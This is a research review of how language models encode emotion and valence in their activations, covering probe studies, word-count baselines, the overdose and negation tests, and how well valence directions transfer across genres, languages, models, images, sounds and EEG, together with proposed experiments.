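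In four of the six models, all but the tuned Llama-3-8B and the base Gemma-2-9B, the activations grouped more by whether a text came from the set with emotion words than by its emotion. Keeman measured this with silhouette scores, which show how much closer items are to their own group than to the nearest other group. The two sets also differ in author and style, so this grouping may have little to do with emotion words. Still, in most of the models, the emotion that a grief vignette shares with "I was devastated" affected the activations less than the difference between the two kinds of text.

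### Ordinary words as clues

Keeman checked his vignettes against lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and against two longer lists of positive and negative words. Nearly all the vignettes contained no listed emotion word and at most one listed positive or negative word. He concluded that the models could not be relying on keywords.

That conclusion holds for the words on the lists, but a classifier trained on the texts could learn other clues, such as "urn" or "signature", that nobody would list as emotion words. Barenholtz, for instance, could identify an emotion from averages of fixed word vectors, even in stories that did not name it.

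*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) gives an idea of how well a classifier can identify emotions from word counts alone. It used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions. Some name a feeling, but others don't, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball." A classifier trained on word counts, with more weight on rarer words, identified the emotion 54.6% of the time, where chance is 10%. The best probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B reached 63.6%. The word-count classifier's improvement over chance was therefore about five-sixths of the probe's (44.6 points compared with 53.6). That fraction might be smaller for texts that name no emotions, but we can't determine how much smaller from Keeman's word lists.

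### A larger set of vignettes

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), released in April, provides a larger collection of 480 texts. It includes 192 emotional vignettes, four for each combination of eight emotions and six topics, such as financial betrayal and caring for a relative. Each has a neutral version with the same characters, objects and setting. The collection also has 48 vignettes that convey milder emotions and 48 texts that are vivid but convey no emotion.

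In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, the balance is zero and his brother has signed six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the balance has grown by 4% and the six transactions are automatic deposits. The close match removes many differences that a probe could otherwise use to tell the versions apart. However, a growing college fund is mildly good news, so this pair partly compares bad with good rather than emotional with neutral.

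Keeman also tested the collection with existing programs, including VADER, which scores sentiment from a list of words and some simple rules. The 192 emotional vignettes and their 192 neutral partners form 36,864 possible pairs of one emotional and one neutral text. From his test statistic for VADER, 11,500.5, we calculate that the emotional text had the more negative score in 69% of these pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.69. A small transformer trained to classify emotions did only slightly better, at 0.73.

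The strongly positive or negative words that VADER recognised included "died", "wrong" and "approved", but none named an emotion. Keeman therefore argues that VADER's scores reflected the content of the stories and not leaked emotion words. That is a fair defence of how he built the collection, but the comparison with neutral texts cannot rule out associations with ordinary words such as "died", especially since VADER was not trained on these texts and a trained classifier would probably do better.

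The same check is more encouraging for valence, because VADER tended to reverse good and bad. Its median score was slightly positive for rage, grief and loathing, and negative for admiration and amazement. If a model's activations placed admiration on the positive side and grief on the negative side, VADER's word values could not explain it.

The collection could support such a test, because many of the positive vignettes reverse the outcome of a negative situation. Subtracting the activation for each neutral text from that for its emotional partner would remove much of the effect of the characters and setting. Comparing the results for ecstasy and admiration with those for grief and rage would then cancel much of the salience these emotions share.

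No published study seems to have done this. Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, has two projects on emotion in models, but neither is about valence. It lists ongoing work on whether models use perpendicular directions to detect emotions and to name them, and it plans to release a version of Gemma with the circuits for detecting emotion suppressed.

### A cheerful message about an overdose

Sofroniew and colleagues used the opposite approach, keeping the words almost entirely fixed. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message from a user who feels great because some Tylenol has taken all the pain away, and who asks for help getting more. The versions differ by a single digit, which changes the dose the user has taken from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg.

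In the later layers, the researchers' story-based vector for "terrified" was more active in the 8,000 mg version. The difference was largest at the colon just before the assistant's reply.

This example is useful because sentiment and valence are opposed. The user expresses delight in both versions, but in one, something terrible is happening to them. Counting pleasant and unpleasant words would give the two messages nearly the same score, probably a favourable one. The "terrified" vector instead tracked the danger that the user hadn't noticed.

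The model may have learned from its training text that "8000mg" and "Tylenol" often appear near "overdose". This would still be an association, but it would depend on the number, the unit and the drug together. In a related test, Sofroniew and colleagues varied the dose in a plain sentence about back pain, and the emotion vectors' activations varied with it. A model that responds this way to many doses has learned something close to how dangerous each dose is.

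The result has two other limits. First, the activation just before the reply may reflect the worried answer the model is about to give. But Sofroniew and colleagues also found the difference within the user's message, and they interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. Second, "terrified" is only one of 171 vectors. It lies towards the unpleasant end of their first principal component, but this test doesn't show whether a failed exam or a lost job would activate the same direction.

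### "Hard", "good" and "not"

In another test, a user married for ten years says that things have been either really "hard" or really "good" lately. Both versions then have the same sentence about a big anniversary party. At the changed word, the versions differed most in the early layers. During the shared sentence, they hardly differed in the early layers but still differed in the late ones. At the colon before the reply, the "happy" vector was much more active in the "good" version.

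The same party sentence has a different representation depending on what came before it, so the signal can't be responding only to the current word. But this is weaker evidence than the overdose example, because "hard" and "good" are already unpleasant and pleasant words, and attention could simply copy their valence forward.

The same caution applies to a test with two people in different moods. When a word such as "her" referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and stronger in the later ones. The model had linked the emotion to the right person, but it got the emotion from an emotion word in the text.

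Sofroniew and colleagues also compared messages in which users said they were feeling an emotion with messages in which they said they were not. At the emotion word, the early layers responded about equally to both. By the late layers, the emotion vector's activation was near zero when the user denied the emotion but still strongly positive when the user reported it. Tigges and colleagues found a similar effect of negation in GPT-2 small, though there the activation changed sign. A drop to near zero makes sense for a vector that represents one emotion, because someone who isn't happy may be sad, angry or feeling nothing in particular.

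### From the word to the situation

| What changed | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg | No clear difference at the digit | "Terrified" more active at the dangerous dose, especially just before the reply |
| "Hard" or "good" | Large difference at the changed word, very little in the shared sentence | Difference continues through the shared sentence and into the start of the reply |
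| "Feeling" or "not feeling" | Similar activation at the emotion word | Activation near zero in the negated version |

The structure of a transformer explains why the difference takes several layers to appear. In the overdose message, the digit comes before the name of the drug. Attention only brings information from earlier tokens, so no layer can represent an overdose of Tylenol at the digit. Attention can combine the drug with the amount only from the word "Tylenol" onward. Later layers can then use the combination, and attention can carry the result to the end of the message.

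The words "hard" and "good" are themselves unpleasant and pleasant, so the difference appears in the early layers. It appears in the party sentence only after attention has moved it there.

Hollowell's measurements in Gemma 2 27B fit this account. The correlation between his valence component and human ratings was .479 in the embedding table and barely changed over the first 22 of the model's 46 layers, averaging .465 in the first 12 and .476 in the next ten. The average then rose to .685 in layers 22 to 26 and .735 in layers 27 to 34. He used the same stories throughout, so different texts can't explain the rise. The rise comes at about the depth where we would expect the meaning of the situation to replace the valence of its words, although we can't tell from the correlation alone whether this is the cause.

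Keeman's main result and the overdose result may also have different explanations, because they appear at different depths. His probes could detect emotional text within the first tenth of some models' layers, before much context is available. Danger from a dose appeared only in later layers. Models may therefore detect salience early from a scene's vocabulary, and determine later whether the event is good or bad for someone. A direct comparison would need both measurements in the same model.

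### Good and bad versions of the same event

These tests rule out the simplest explanation, that a model responds only to words that name emotions. The overdose result also shows that the "terrified" signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't come from just counting pleasant and unpleasant words. Models could still be relying on learned associations with ordinary words and phrases, or on separate signals for danger, loss and betrayal that share no common valence direction.

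Berg and Kaiser come closest to building a valence direction without emotion words. Most of the passages they used show a pleasant or unpleasant state through what happens. For example, a doctor says a shadow on a scan is nothing in a passage about relief, and a lift climbs towards the floor where the boss is waiting in one about dread. But the pleasant and unpleasant passages describe different events, so the direction may also reflect differences in setting, such as between kitchens, clinics and offices.

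The missing experiment would compare good and bad outcomes of the same event without using emotional words. Venkatesh's messages reverse the outcome but announce it with words like "accepted" and "rejected", while Keeman's vignettes avoid such words but are paired with neutral ones. The college fund example could combine the two approaches, with one version where the balance is unexpectedly large, one where the account is empty, and one where the balance is what the father expected. A valence direction should place the third version between the other two, but a salience signal should not.

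Researchers could also use exactly the same words in both versions. For example, one version could be "The ward had one free bed. The nurse gave it to Ana and left Ben in the corridor." The other would swap the names, which reverses the outcome for Ana. Both could then continue with "For Ana, this was", and the researchers would record the activation at "was". A classifier that uses only word counts, or the average of fixed word vectors, must give both versions the same score. A probe can separate them only if the activation contains information about who got the bed.

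*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) already provides 1,000 similar scenes, each with an event that is good for one person and bad for another. In one, a raffle board lists one woman as the winner and another as the runner-up. A language model wrote the scenes under a ban on about 70 emotional words and phrases, including "smiles" and "frowns". Two people then labelled how each character would feel. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on 84% of the positive emotions and 89% of the negative ones.

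So far, Bommana and colleagues have used the scenes to test models' answers. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 67.3 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed emotions and false alarms. Many of its errors came from labelling joy or gratitude as relief. All three emotions are positive, so the score probably understates how well the model can tell who is pleased. Swapping the names in these scenes, where the grammar allows it, would turn them into a test of internal valence.

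Researchers should find the direction using one group of events and test it on another, so that a probe can't just memorise which bed and raffle outcomes are good. They should also train word-count and embedding classifiers on the same events for comparison, and examine several layers of the model. They could then copy activations from the version where Ana gets the bed into the version where she doesn't, and check whether the model's reply to Ana changes from sympathy to relief.

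Even with this design, a model might learn that "gave it to" followed by a name is good for that person. Some scenes should therefore have the nurse give out something unwelcome, such as an extra night shift. "Gave it to Ana" would then be good news in some scenes and bad news in others, so a valence signal would have to depend on what the nurse gave her.

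## Carrying the direction to new domains, languages and models

A direction fitted to one group of events may fail on other kinds of text, in other languages or in other models. The basic transfer test is to fit a direction to one kind of text, then project another kind onto it without refitting. If the direction still orders the new texts from bad to good, it captures something that both kinds of text share.

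Studies of transfer often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The same frozen direction works elsewhere.
- The same recipe works elsewhere, so refitting on new texts also gives a direction that follows valence. The new direction may point somewhere else.
- Two sets of activations have a similar shape, so emotions that are close together in one are close together in the other.

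Suppose good and bad film reviews lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while good and bad medical news lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Refitting the direction in each domain separates good from bad perfectly, and the two pairs of points have the same shape, because good and bad are 2 apart in each. But the film direction, (1, 0), gives all the medical news a score of 0.

A researcher can't simply reuse a frozen direction from one model in another. The tenth number in one model's activations has no particular connection with the tenth number in another's, and activations often differ in length between models. Studies across models therefore compare orderings or shapes, or fit a map from one model to the other.

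### From hymns to Facebook posts

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, tested frozen directions on three collections of sentences that people had rated for valence. The first is literary and includes Sylvia Plath's poetry, Hemingway's prose and Danish hymns from 1798 to 1873. The second, EmoBank, draws on sources such as letters, blogs, newspapers, essays and travel guides. The third consists of Facebook posts. For each collection, they used the mean difference between clearly positive and clearly negative sentences as the direction, then correlated projections onto it with the human ratings.

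| Tested on | Fitted to literature | Fitted to EmoBank | Fitted to Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | .66 | .65 | .64 |
| EmoBank | .67 | .70 | .66 |
| Facebook | .66 | .66 | .68 |

Moving to a new collection lowered the correlation by at most .04. By comparison, a sentiment classifier trained on tweets reached .74 on the Facebook posts but only .60 on the literary texts. (These are rank correlations, so a direction could do well here even if every hymn scored higher than every Facebook post.)

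The results were weakest for travel guides (.56 to .59) and essays (.55 to .63). Transfer explains little of why travel guides scored low, because even the direction fitted to EmoBank, which contains them, reached only .58. The human raters also agreed less about travel guides than about any other kind of text in EmoBank. The loss from transfer was clearer for essays, where the result fell from .63 with the EmoBank direction to .55 with the Facebook one.

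Neutral sentences lay to one side of the line between positive and negative ones, much as neutral outcomes did in the maze experiment. This pattern would fit a separate signal for salience.

This is good evidence that a frozen direction can work across genres, but it comes from a single model that turns whole sentences into vectors. That model learned to give similar sentences similar vectors, which is a different task from predicting text. Lyngbaek and colleagues also did not control for shared vocabulary. Testing on Danish hymns does not solve this problem, even though they have few words in common with English Facebook posts. A multilingual model can give a Danish word and its English translation similar vectors, so a direction that tracked only pleasant and unpleasant words could still work in both languages.

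### English words, other languages

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) applied an English direction, unchanged, to ten other languages. The direction was the mean difference between a model's activations on very pleasant and very unpleasant English words. They steered the model both ways along it while the model continued neutral sentences such as "He turned on the computer". A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-3-4B.

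| Language | Right sentiment | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| German | 91.8% | 98.4% | 90.7% |
| Japanese | 89.3% | 88.6% | 80.2% |
| Basque | 56.0% | 96.0% | 54.7% |
| Hausa | 60.8% | 90.0% | 54.6% |
| Javanese | 62.5% | 66.0% | 37.8% |
| Sundanese | 56.8% | 50.3% | 25.6% |

The direction transfers well to German and Japanese. In Basque the model stayed in the language but often missed the target sentiment, and in Sundanese it also switched to another language about half the time. Each prompt had one positive and one negative target, so text that ignored the steering would match the target sentiment at most half the time on average. Every language in the table exceeds that limit, though Basque and Sundanese do so only slightly. The other two models did much worse. For Qwen3-4B, success fell from 44.5% in English to 1.8% in Hausa, and for Llama-3.2-3B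 it fell from 66.4% in English to 4.7% in Javanese.

Yet when Laurent and colleagues refitted the direction with words from other languages, it hardly changed. The cosine between the English and Javanese directions was .983 in Gemma, .912 in Qwen and .968 in Llama. Steering Javanese text almost always failed in Llama, so two languages can have nearly the same direction even though steering along it affects them very differently.

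The cosines are also weaker evidence than they look, because the word lists are automatic translations of a single English list and keep its valence ratings. If a model represents each word and its translation alike, directions built from these lists will be similar whether or not they capture valence. A few dimensions with extreme values, like those Macocco and colleagues found in other models, could raise the cosines further. Comparing a direction built from two arbitrary word lists with one built from their translations would show how much of the similarity is due to valence.

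Other studies report similar agreement. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, built a valence direction for a robot's face from 50 pleasant and 50 unpleasant English words. The direction's scores for other words correlated with human ratings at .84, and a direction rebuilt from Chinese words reached .82. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares emotion-detection task vectors extracted separately in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Cosine similarities between the languages' vectors ranged from .94 to .96 in Qwen3-8B and from .85 to .93 in Llama-3.1-8B. Those vectors may mostly represent the task, which is the same in every language, rather than the emotions.

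In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used whole sentences instead of words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations for neutral sentences rewritten to express it. They then compared these averages with averages for the same emotions in eight collections of human writing, including English tweets, Hindi short stories and old German plays. The mean cosines between the two sets of averages ranged from .83 to .94 across five models, and were about as high for other languages as for English.

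A high cosine between two averages for joy means little unless the cosine between joy and grief is lower. If the average for joy is (10, 1) and the average for grief is (10, −1), their cosine is 99/101 ≈ .98, even though their second coordinates, the only ones that differ, have opposite signs. Subtracting the overall average first would remove the shared 10, but it is unclear from the paper's description of this comparison whether the researchers did so.

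Reichman and colleagues' other tests are less exposed to this problem, and the results are more modest. Linear classifiers restricted to the main directions of the rewritten sentences identified emotions in human writing with 39 to 47% accuracy, which is above chance. The researchers also checked whether the distances between activations stayed the same from one collection to another. About half the layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 distorted these distances badly. They conclude that the directions are shared, but not the exact geometry.

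### The same recipe gives different directions

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* separates the effect of the model from the effect of the stories. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote nine stories for every one of the 171 emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues used. The researchers then built emotion vectors in both models from both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation across layers between the first principal component and human valence ratings.

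| Model | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | .72 | .76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | .79 | .83 |

The recipe works in both models with both sets of stories. The researchers compared the layers within each model to see whether it keeps producing the same direction. The layers can be compared because they all add to the same list of numbers.

They measured shape with centred kernel alignment (CKA). To compute it, a researcher subtracts the average from the emotion vectors at each layer, then makes a table of the dot products between every pair of emotions. If K and L are the tables for two layers,

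CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. In the example with film reviews and medical news, both tables are (1, −1; −1, 1), so the CKA is 1 even though the two valence directions are perpendicular.

Similarly, the shape in Apertus was nearly constant within the last ten layers, but with Apertus's own stories, the absolute cosine between valence directions from different layers never exceeded .49. In Gemma, the CKA between any two layers was at least .73, but with Apertus's stories, the first component's correlation with valence fell to almost zero by layer 18. Valence was probably still represented there, but it was no longer the largest difference between the emotions.

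The choice of stories also changed the direction, and Gemma's stories gave more consistent directions across layers in both models. With only nine stories per emotion, some of the instability may be noise. Correlations of about .8 across models show that the method is reliable, but not that each model has one fixed valence direction. A monitor fitted at one layer may not work at another.

### A valence axis from nine stories

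*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, from June 2026, describes a method that needs far less text. The researchers wrote one very short story for each of eight emotions and a neutral one about queuing at a post office. In the joy story, "you" receive an acceptance letter from a programme you had forgotten applying to. In the sadness story, "you" sort through photographs of a friend who has died.

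A language model then paraphrased each story 50 times. The researchers averaged the second-to-last layer's last-token activations for each story and computed the first principal component of the nine averages. They chose its sign so that joy was positive. The component accounted for 41 to 58% of the variation among the averages, depending on the model.

The axis probably reflects more than the difference between story subjects, such as acceptance letters and the deaths of friends, because it also worked on other texts. Paraphrases could not show this, since they keep a story's subject. Without refitting, the axis scored .80 and .86 on two further sets of film reviews, .93 on tweets and .94 on Yelp reviews, where chance is .5. It is unclear how this compares with ordinary training, because the paper gives both .837 and .951 as the score of a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled film-review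 sentences.

The researchers also replaced the content words in the stories with invented ones, keeping the grammar and words like "the" and "of". The resulting axis scored about .52 on film reviews. This control, which they call their most decisive, rules out sentence structure as the source of the axis. But replacing the words also removes the events, so an axis based on word associations and one based on good and bad outcomes should both fail.

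Radwan, who published a second version of the recipe in August, found that an axis built from only the nine emotion words scored .50 on film reviews in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An axis built from about 50 short passages per emotion scored .77. Emotion names are therefore not enough to build the axis, though other words in the passages might be.

The June researchers repeated the recipe for arousal, but it failed in text. The arousal axis correlated with human ratings of words at .18 or less, compared with .70 for valence. They argue that if the recipe merely produced some emotional scale from any set of stories, it would have worked for both. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a lexical axis, because Sun and colleagues found the same pattern for isolated words.

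They also built axes for 20 other concepts, such as politeness and urgency. An axis for one concept sorted examples of another with an average score of .83, after they chose whichever sign of the axis worked better. So transfer to a new task does not show that an axis represents that task's concept in particular.

### Fourteen models

The researchers applied the recipe to 14 language models. They projected written descriptions of 28 video clips onto each model's axis and compared the results with valence ratings from 123 viewers.

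| Models | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Six Qwen3 models (0.6B to 32B) and Mistral-7B | .93 to .94 |
| Llama-4-Scout, Gemma-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Phi-2 | .65 to .83 |
| Pythia-1.4B, TinyLlama-1.1B and BLOOM-560M | .03 to .28 |

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* attributes the pattern to modern training rather than size, since the smallest Qwen3 model did about as well as the largest. The older models may still have a valence direction despite their low scores. Tigges and colleagues found one in Pythia-1.4b that could flip half of the model's verdicts on real film reviews. Valence was probably not the largest difference between the nine stories in that model.

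The paper also reports an agreement of .995 between the axes of the six Qwen3 models, and of .585 on average between Qwen3 and other families. It calls these figures cosines, but the Qwen3 models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so a direct cosine between their axes is undefined. The figures probably compare how the axes score the same clips, which would make them evidence that the axes rank the clips similarly.

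Results across languages were mixed. The researchers translated the stories into Japanese, Arabic and Russian, rebuilt the axis from each translation, and tested it on English film reviews. With Qwen3-4B, the scores fell to chance. With mT0-base, a smaller model trained on many languages, the scores were higher than the original English score. The axes built from English, Spanish and French stories had cosines of .16 to .47 with one another, far below the .91 or more that Laurent and colleagues found between directions built from translated words. Nine stories may be too few to give a stable axis in every language, but the contrast also suggests that much of the agreement in the word-based studies comes from matching words one by one.

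### Images, sounds and brain recordings

Both versions of the recipe extend beyond text. In June, the researchers replaced the nine stories with nine images and used a model that represents images. The resulting axis correlated at .87 with people's valence ratings of photographs. In August, Radwan built an axis from sounds, and it scored .91 on 50 kinds of noise, including laughter and chainsaws.

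Each of these axes was refitted in a different model, and Radwan states that they are "not literally the same vector". The axes share an ordering from unpleasant to pleasant, which several unrelated models could learn because people's pictures, sounds and sentences all follow it.

Another result in the August paper, presented there as transfer between these kinds of data, reflects only how well the image axis works. Radwan trained a two-parameter classifier on the projections of text, then applied it to the projections of images, where it scored .961. The classifier turns a projection x into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + b))). As long as a is positive, a higher projection gives a higher probability, so the classifier keeps the images in the same order. The score depends only on that order, which is why classifiers trained on sounds or brain recordings also scored .961 on images.

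The brain recordings are EEG, which measures electrical activity through the scalp. The unsupervised method failed on them, scoring .512, because joy and fear both came out positive. Radwan therefore used valence labels to fit the EEG axis, which scored .72 on people whose recordings were not used in the fitting.

In the June study, researchers had instead used EEG to predict the language model's score for a description of each of the 28 clips. They fitted a regression on 160 EEG measurements, averaged over 123 people. For clips left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the model's scores at .80. The same measurements predicted the viewers' own valence ratings with a correlation of .86, so any score that orders the clips roughly as people do should give a similar result. Much of the signal may also come from the nine clips showing anger, amusement or tenderness. At the best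 single electrode and frequency, the correlation was .87 for those clips and −.02 for the other 19.

### Transfer that vocabulary can't explain

Words like "terrible" are bad in almost any genre, so a direction that tracks only words could still transfer from one genre to another. Transfer is evidence against the lexical view only if the two kinds of text share little relevant vocabulary, or if the same words are good in one and bad in the other.

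A sarcasm test by Liu and colleagues comes closest to this. They placed each of 200 positive remarks after a sentence describing either a favourable or an adverse situation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the valence projection at the main positive word in the remark, such as "well", averaged .22 lower after the adverse situation. A fixed score for each word can't explain that drop, but a running tally of word scores could, because the adverse situations probably contain unpleasant words whose scores attention can carry forward.

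Their direction also comes from the vectors the model uses to choose its next word. A projection onto it at the last layer mostly measures whether the model is about to produce pleasant or unpleasant words. Unpleasant words are more likely after an account of something going wrong, whatever the remark means.

A stricter test could follow the pattern of the "accepted" and "rejected" messages about a department and a judge, but with neutral words:

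| | "grew" | "shrank" |
|---|---|---|
| "My savings …" | Good for the speaker | Bad for the speaker |
| "My tumour …" | Bad for the speaker | Good for the speaker |

A direction fitted to the savings messages could fail on the tumour messages even if the model represents valence perfectly, so a failure would be ambiguous. Suppose a model represents valence as one number and growth as another. "My savings grew" is (1, 1) and "My savings shrank" is (−1, −1), so the fitted direction is an equal mix of valence and growth. "My tumour shrank" is (1, −1) and "My tumour grew" is (−1, 1), so both project to zero and the direction can't distinguish them.

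The researcher should instead fit the direction to events that involve neither word, such as exam results and job interviews, and then use it unchanged to compare the two messages in each row. A direction that tracks good and bad should put the better message higher in both rows, whereas a tally of separate words can do so in only one. Comparing within rows also keeps the unpleasantness of "tumour" from affecting the result.

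The test needs many nouns, including some that rarely occur with these verbs, such as a pile of unanswered letters or a damp patch on the ceiling. Otherwise the model could rely on stock phrases about tumours.

The same messages would also make tests of transfer across languages and models more informative. A researcher could fit the direction in English and test it on Basque translations of the messages, where a translated word list would still get one row wrong. To compare two models, the researcher could fit a map between their activations using only neutral sentences, use the map to transfer the direction to the second model, and test it there on the same messages.
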